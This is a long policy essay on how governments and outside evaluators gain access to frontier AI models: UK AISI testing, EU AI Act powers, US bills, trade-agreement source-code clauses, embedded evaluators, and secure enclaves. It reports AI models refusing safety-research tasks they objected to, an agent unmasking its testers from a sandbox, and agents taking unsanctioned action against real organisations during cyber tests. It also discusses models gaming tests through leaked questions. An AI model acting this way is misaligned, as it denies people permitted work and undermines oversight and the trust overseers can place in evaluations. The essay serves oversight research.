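Britain's AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it models to evaluate before deployment, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, which attributes some of the companies' trust in the institute to its success in hiring from leading AI companies. UK AISI says its work with Google DeepMind also includes shared data and joint research, for example on whether developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The British government has broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere that commit the companies to work with the institute.

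The institute publishes more about American models than the American government does. In April 2026 it reported continued improvement in the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of the risk of misuse (UK AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises results from two years of testing. Evidently a government can publish a useful summary of a closed model's abilities without the developer cutting off its access.

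In another British study, the institute tested whether four models, including a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used them to carry it out. According to Nexairi's summary of the study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026), the testers confirmed no case of deliberate sabotage. However, the Opus preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused tasks relevant to safety research, sometimes because they objected to the direction of the work. The models could not reliably tell the test from real use, which makes the result more convincing, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. Hiding a test from a model may get harder. In a separate experiment, the institute placed an AI agent in a sealed-off computer environment and tried to hide who was running it, but the agent named the institute,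 identified one of its operators and reconstructed part of its research history.

Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" (UK AISI). The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the institute changed its test procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). No earlier certifier had this problem, because products such as breath testers cannot act outside the laboratory. Developers now have good reason to ask how a government will contain their models, as well as how it will protect their secrets. The incident also strengthens the case for publishing containment rules, because people outside both the company and the government can get hurt.

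The American framework could reduce Britain's access to unreleased models. Under Order 14409, the US government gets its 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Nobody outside the arrangement knows whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments at all. If the American review comes first and takes the full 30 days, a company that also wants a British test before release has to delay its launch or give the British testers only a few days at the end. The British institute could still test the model after release, as any customer can, but by then the developer would have less reason to wait for the results.

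## Laws that let regulators demand AI models and source code

American and British testers see only what a developer agrees to show them, but the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents about a general-purpose AI model and then access to the model itself. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or recognises faces.

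| Provision | Who can use it | What they can see | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | The Commission | Documents and other information about a general-purpose model | A request that gives its purpose and a deadline |
| Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model, up to source code and weights | The documents were not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
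| Article 74 | National market surveillance authorities | Documents and data sets of a high-risk system, and its source code | For the code, other checks must have failed first |
| Annex VII | Notified bodies (approved assessors) | Data sets of a high-risk system, and the trained model | For the model, other checks must have failed first |

The powers over general-purpose models are in force, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. In an amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, it cited late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. An authority may demand source code only to check a system against those requirements, so it has no basis for doing so until they apply.

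### General-purpose models

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider (a developer that puts a model on the market) for the documentation the Act already requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge compliance. The Commission still relies on the developer's own answers, and similar reliance on Boeing was the weak point in the approval of the 737 MAX. But the request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

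Article 92 goes further by letting the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model if the documents do not show whether the provider is complying. The office can also evaluate the most capable models, without first requesting documents, to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The article mentions programming interfaces and source code but not model weights.

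The Commission filled that gap in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026. Access can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the evaluator is using it. It can extend to everything the provider's own employees can see, and beyond. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluator, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed, which matters when an evaluator has to send a model a hundred thousand prompts before a deadline. The engineers in Banbury had comparable freedom with Huawei's code, but only because Huawei had agreed to it.

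The Commission can also make a provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that could read the test prompts could train its next version to pass them. However, Charnock and colleagues recommend access logs as one safeguard against leaks, and without them a company would find it hard to prove that a leak came from the evaluator. The sensible compromise would be for the Commission to keep its own log.

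Access to the hosting infrastructure could help an evaluator check whether the model it examined is the one in use. The evaluator could compute a hash of the weights it tested and compare it with a hash of the weights serving customers. The regulation does not require this comparison. It would also have to be repeated after every update, and it would not cover the filters and instructions around the model unless the evaluator compared those too.

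When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners or staff with a provider, and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous twelve months. It does not have to exclude experts with such ties. A strict ban would probably have ruled out many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, since much of that experience comes from working with the developers. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

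### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. The requests covered safety, security and copyright.

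OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about incidents that summer in which their AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the two companies' volunteered documents insufficient. That finding could matter because an inadequate response to a formal request is one of the two grounds for demanding the model itself. No such demand was publicly known by early December.

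Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, both reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover an unreleased model in an internal test. However, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, which would make little sense if its powers began only at release. If the companies' argument prevailed, the EU would have compulsory access only to released models, while Britain and the United States would have voluntary access to unreleased ones.

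Staffing is a more immediate limit. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when enforcement began. The Banbury centre had about as many for a single vendor. The AI Office also has not decided how it would use the deepest forms of access. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November, it asked experts what evaluators working inside a developer should see and when the developer should be able to redact their reports.

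### High-risk systems

The law protects the source code of high-risk systems much more strongly. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety, full access to a system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, where their work requires it. They can see the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

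Examining data and running tests before asking for source code is reasonable for most faults. If a recruitment tool marks down women, the data and some well-chosen test applications will usually reveal it. This order works badly for rare or deliberate faults, because tests seldom find them and clean results make it seem unnecessary to ask for the code. An authority could reply that no amount of testing can settle whether a system has a hidden trigger, so testing is insufficient for that question from the start. That seems the better reading, but a provider with good lawyers would contest it.

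Some systems must also pass an assessment before sale by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved. The provider chooses the body, as American voting machine makers choose a laboratory. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can currently need this assessment. Under Annex VII, the notified body can demand more evidence and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after exhausting all other reasonable means.

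The text lets a market authority ask for source code and an assessor ask for weights, but neither passage expressly grants access to both. For a neural network, the weights are more useful than the source code, as aircraft certifiers have found.

Annex VII deals with changes better than most of the older schemes. The provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the system. The notified body also audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The transition rules are weaker. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

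### Confidentiality and fines

Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, everyone involved in applying the law must protect trade secrets, including source code. This covers the staff of private assessors, whereas the American Trade Secrets Act omits engineers at private test laboratories. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects the company, but an evaluator who wants to compare this year's model with last year's has to request the old data again.

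The duty of confidentiality does not apply where EU trade secret law permits disclosure, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. The Commission can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. Such sharing might one day let the EU and Britain avoid testing the same model twice, though a developer that trusts one regulator may not trust the other.

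Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe how different audiences get different information under the Act. A few people receive sensitive information under a duty of confidence, while the public gets a summary of the training data. This arrangement depends on stopping companies from calling everything a secret. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), companies could weaken the Act's transparency duties by claiming that even a system's basic functions are proprietary.

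In cases that may lead to a fine, the July regulation lets the Commission require a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not respond, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It may also publish a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the owner at least a week's notice. When the accused company wants to see other firms' papers in the file, the Commission can limit access to named outside lawyers and experts, much as an American court does with a protective order.

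A provider that refuses access, or answers misleadingly, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the ceiling is €1.2 billion. Some developers might think their weights are worth more than that, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, pointed out in September that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company willing to pay the fine, losing the European market is a stronger threat.

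### State laws and bills in the United States

American state law mostly regulates what developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

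Keeping the text is useful only if somebody can read it, and SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to do so. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably obtain it in an investigation. The state does receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

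The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 improved on California's SB 53 by separating what the public may read from what the regulator may read. It let a developer redact the public copy of its safety plan, but gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so the June text is better read as an alternative design than as the rule New York's developers will face.

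In September 2025, before either state law's start date, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal proposal that comes closest to the European powers. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying the models trained with the most computing power unless they took part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and architecture details on request. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

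Unlike the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the bill does not require the government to try less intrusive measures first. Choosing the Energy Department makes some sense because it protects nuclear weapons secrets. But contractors run most of the department's laboratories, so a developer would want the statute to include a duty of secrecy and a penalty for breaking it.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill in September 2026 that would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Mills, the bill allows penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If a refusal counted as one violation, a company with a turnover of $40 billion would have to refuse for about thirteen years before its penalties could reach the maximum the EU could fine it at once.

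Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The power to block training would give officials more of a company's secrets than any test of a finished model, because officials judging a model that does not exist yet would need its training plans and early results. Companies guard these closely, and they would be very useful to a competitor.

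David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. It is fair to suspect this when a market leader proposes the rules, and large companies could afford resident evaluators more easily than small ones. But the charge is less persuasive because the plan would let the government stop the proposer's own training runs.

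### Trade agreements that protect source code

A country that wants to compel access to source code may already have promised other countries not to do so. American negotiators began seeking such promises in the 2010s, mainly because software companies feared that governments, especially China's, would require them to hand over code as a condition of entering a market.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each government from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. It covers only software whose owner comes from one of the other two countries, so it doesn't stop the United States from demanding code from American developers. A law like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could conflict with the agreement only when applied to Canadian or Mexican companies, such as Canada's Cohere.

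The article has an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to make its code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. This plainly covers a regulator's investigation of an accident caused by a model, but probably not a rule that every developer must deposit its code before selling anything.

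Routine certification lies between them. Suppose Canada required its regulator to examine the source code of every powerful AI model before sale. On a narrow reading, "specific" means that the regulator needs a particular reason to look at a particular company, so the scheme would breach the agreement. On a broader reading, each examination is specific because it concerns one named model. The broader reading has more support in the wording, because regulators conduct inspections and examinations on a schedule, without suspecting anyone, and the list separately includes investigations for cases where they suspect someone.

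A second, less discussed difficulty is that the exception lets only a "regulatory body or judicial authority" demand the code, and many certifiers are neither. American voting machine laboratories are private companies, as are many European notified bodies. A government could collect the code itself and pass it to a laboratory under a duty of secrecy, but that would revive the fear of government storage that originally made vendors resist.

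The trade agreement between the EU and Britain has a wider ban. Article 207 forbids either side to require access to source code owned by a company from the other, whether or not access is a condition of sale. But it confirms that the agreement's general exceptions apply to measures taken in a certification procedure. Those exceptions cover aims such as protecting health, and usually require the government to show that its measure is necessary. Separate provisions preserve the power of courts, competition authorities and online safety regulators to demand access.

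The strict conditions in the EU's Article 74 make the inspector's job harder, but they would also provide most of the EU's defence if Britain complained about a demand for a British company's code. Before making the demand, a market authority must have shown that the code is necessary and that other checks fell short. The EU's powers to investigate systemic risks in general-purpose models don't require these steps, although the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic could not object on the basis of a trade agreement, since the EU has none with the United States that contains a source code clause.

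Critics think the exceptions are too uncertain to rely on. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that these clauses could hinder software accountability. Even without losing a case, a government may leave inspection powers out of a law to avoid a dispute. Defenders answer that the exceptions already cover legitimate regulators, and that without a ban a government could use "certification" as a pretext to obtain a foreign company's code and give it to a local rival. The American government moved partly toward the critics' position in October 2023, when it withdrew its support for a source code clause in World Trade Organization talks, saying that Congress needed room to regulate. The text that most participants settled on in July 2024 does not contain such a clause.

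The clauses may protect frontier models less than either side assumes. They cover source code and, in the USMCA, algorithms expressed in it, which the agreement defines as sequences of steps. Programmers do not write a model's weights, and the EU's own regulation lists them separately from source code. A developer could argue that weights embody an algorithm, but a regulator who demanded only the weights would have a good case that the ban does not apply. The USMCA's digital trade chapter also exempts government procurement, so an agency that buys a model can ask for its source code in the contract without relying on any of these exceptions.

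## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices on company equipment, so that the secrets stay on the premises. Boeing's delegated reviewers and the engineers in Banbury also worked where the software was, but they were employed by the company they were examining. The new evaluators work for other organisations. They are there by contract, and no law obliges either company to keep them.

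### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the final version is too late. By then, the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and a badly behaved model could already have tampered with its successor. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo says the failure behind July's break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

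An evaluator who works on site also holds fewer secrets that a thief could steal. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March (METR, 2026). In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

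Working on site does less to stop know-how passing between companies, which matters because METR now has agreements with two direct competitors. In February, METR (2026) described its precautions, which include practising awkward questions with new staff and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's answers.

### The two sets of terms

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. They can use internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment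 staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls during training, testing and internal use.

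Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its arrangement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and how OpenAI responded. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

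| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, on a continuing basis | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | A set scope for each evaluator |
| Control over publication | No veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay. Transluce may not publish results on unreleased models |
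| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators. It also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

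A narrow scope is reasonable for a six-week trial, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is harder to defend, because access to those models is one of the main reasons for evaluators to work inside a company. The board's safety committee, which is outside management, will receive Transluce's findings in full, but the public and any certifier will not.

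### A published verdict without most of the evidence

METR had shown before October that it would criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of the company's risk reports and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and questions too coarse to give much evidence about the overall risk.

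METR's next major assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI use accounted for most of the acceleration.

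METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so this was the evidence readers most needed to judge whether METR had chosen well among them.

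The arrangement revealed a difference between the public and private versions of an August report by Anthropic that the public could not have learned about otherwise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Neither version was false, but the public one sounded more certain.

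In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026) conceded in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

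Byrne has the stronger argument, since he is now asking only to read the report in confidence. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians might leak or publish the report. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already handles the company's secrets, could read it on Parliament's behalf.

### What each level of assurance can support

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 help show how much these arrangements can establish.

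At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly assess only a particular system. The auditor could conclude, for example, that "this version of the model refused these requests under these conditions". The paper describes this level as the highest reached in practice at the time and recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI generally.

At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the organisation as a whole. An audit at this level could support a claim that the company follows its own safety policy, including for models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The auditor relies on still fewer assumptions at the third level, and at the fourth it can rule out any significant deception.

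Under the proposal, not every auditor would see everything. Depending on the level of the audit and the claim being checked, access might include a model's internals, its training, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The company could show the most sensitive items to a few members of the team on site, or have an AI system summarise material the company cannot share directly.

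By these descriptions, METR's work at Anthropic comes close to the second level, and Transluce's pilot looks more like the first, with unusually good access to one set of tests. Neither could rule out deliberate deception. Six people with an employee's permissions can't read everything a large company writes, and they may not know about a project that managers have kept from most of the staff. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would carry out some of the audits it recommends. They also know better than most people what companies currently let auditors see.

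Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science of auditing is less developed than discussions of it assume. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Good test results may mean only that training taught the model to pass the test. Better access doesn't solve these problems, and heavy redaction makes them worse, because other researchers can't improve a method without seeing the evidence behind it.

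### Who may tell an evaluator what

Embedded evaluators learn much of what matters by talking with employees, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how risky it can be for employees to have such conversations. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) shows that the dismissals had been public for a week by then.

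OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company gave no more specific reason. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job.

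Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

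The public evidence does not show who is right, because that depends on exactly what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee assigned to talk to an evaluator can still share something without permission. An investigator needs people to volunteer facts that nobody thought to ask about, but a company's ordinary confidentiality policy covers nearly everything an employee knows. If the agreement does not make clear what employees may share, a sensible employee will say as little as possible or refer the evaluator to a manager.

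OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots have a section on discussions with employees, so the company at least recognised the issue. A workable rule would list the subjects that any employee may discuss with the evaluator without asking permission, and would bar the company from punishing anyone who did so. Congress gave aircraft manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection after the 737 MAX crashes. OpenAI's agreements, however, are contracts between the company and the evaluators, and an employee who is not a party may be unable to enforce them.

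### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors have very different authority. Federal examiners can look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime, and the bank can't choose them or make them leave.

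Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

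He was writing in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's reports in May and November count against the idea that METR will simply say what Anthropic wants. He is right about authority. Anthropic promised access so publicly that throwing METR out would damage its own reputation. Turning down requests one at a time, or letting the arrangement lapse once the press had moved on, would do much less damage.

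Bank examiners also show that inspection can be useful even when its findings are secret. The public rarely sees their detailed findings, but the examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish its verdict but can't compel Anthropic to act, and no official with power over Anthropic is known to have read the evidence behind the November report.

### What a certifier would have to require

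A government could use reports like METR's as evidence now, particularly when they contain bad news for the company, but it could not safely base a certificate on them alone. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Suppose a law set the limit at a factor of two. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for most of the increase. If "most" means between half and all of the increase, AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.5 to 2. Anthropic would pass, though perhaps only just, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate could put it over the limit. An official with only the published report could not check how METR had interpreted the ambiguous evidence, and would have to rely on METR's judgement.

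The official would therefore need the full report and the right to question its authors. Brundage and colleagues already suggest giving unredacted audits to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. If a federal agency held such a report, the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 would probably keep it from the public.

Evaluators would also need a legal right of access. A statute could list what they may see, require the company to tell the certifier whenever it refuses a request, and let the company object to a particular evaluator only over security or a conflict of interest. The European Commission already has much of this power over general-purpose AI models. It could appoint people from METR or Apollo as its experts, which would give them legal backing to enter the company.

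The company should not pay evaluators directly, since it could then reward the ones it liked. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should see. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better than its own. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but a nonprofit would struggle to watch every major developer permanently on donations. A levy on all large developers, collected and distributed by the certifier, would work better.

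Brundage and colleagues would add an official body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They would also add waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. The waiting periods would answer part of Gyges's complaint, but in such a small field they would also keep out some of the most capable people.

Each report would have to identify the exact model, filters and internal procedures that the evaluators examined. An embedded team is well placed to notice changes in any of these that visiting testers could not detect. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. A certificate could work the same way, and the embedded team would have to tell the certifier as soon as the developer replaced the version the team had examined.

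## Secure enclaves: testing a model that the tester cannot copy

Evaluators embedded in an AI company use the company's computers, and outside testers reach a closed model through the developer's servers. In both cases, the developer could read every test. It could then train its next model on the questions, and a high score from that model would prove little. Evaluators could keep their questions private by running the model on their own machines, but they would need the weights, which the developer won't hand over.

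In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something the other has reason to hide. They argue that most proposals for deeper access protect the developer's secrets but overlook the evaluator's.

### What evaluators need to hide

The test questions most need protection. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of the 31 models it examined had been trained on leaked test questions. Much of this was probably accidental, since developers train on huge amounts of internet text, and a contract does little to prevent accidents. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves.

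Evaluators may want to hide their scoring methods too. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI testing with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software recognised the official laboratory test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. Volkswagen could hardly have done this so precisely without knowing the test in detail. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it runs the model itself and usually knows when an evaluator is testing it.

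The developer has no direct need to read the questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and guarding whatever it receives, and the obvious way to check is to monitor the testing. Some developers promise customers that they keep no logs, but an evaluator can't verify this. When OpenAI's o3 model took the ARC-AGI reasoning test, the test's makers used a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

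One objection to secret tests is that nobody can judge the tester. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could publish more about tests in less sensitive areas. Another objection is that developers know their models best and could help with the testing. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have made the audit more successful if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. The developer could also help with practice questions without seeing the real ones.

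### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain how it can hold one party's model weights and another party's test questions at the same time.

The protection begins with secret numbers that the manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, burns into each processor at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

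Each time an enclave starts, the chip also generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data, and the key disappears when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, but the parties also need to know which program will handle it. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip puts these hashes, called measurements, in a signed report called the attestation, along with a public key that the enclave has just created. A user who ties the connection to that key can be sure that the data will go only to the enclave described in the report.

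A hash by itself shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. If the source code is public and the builds are reproducible, anyone can compute the expected hash. Huawei could not show this kind of match between source code and compiled software in Britain. Without it, nobody can tell which source code an attested hash corresponds to.

Before sending anything, each party checks the manufacturer's signature, compares every measurement with the expected value, and confirms that the report is new by checking that it includes a random number the party has just supplied. If the developer added a line to the program that sent each question to the developer's servers, the program's hash would change, the evaluator's software would detect the mismatch, and the questions would never leave the evaluator's computer.

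The lowest layers are an exception, because chip makers don't publish the source code of their firmware. The attestation includes the firmware's version, though, so a user can reject an outdated one.

### Approving code that neither side can fully read

A genuine enclave will run a program exactly as written, even if the program is designed to cheat one of the parties, so both parties have to approve the program before it runs. This is easy when the program is not secret. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances can agree on a few lines of public code that compare the balances, print the result and delete everything.

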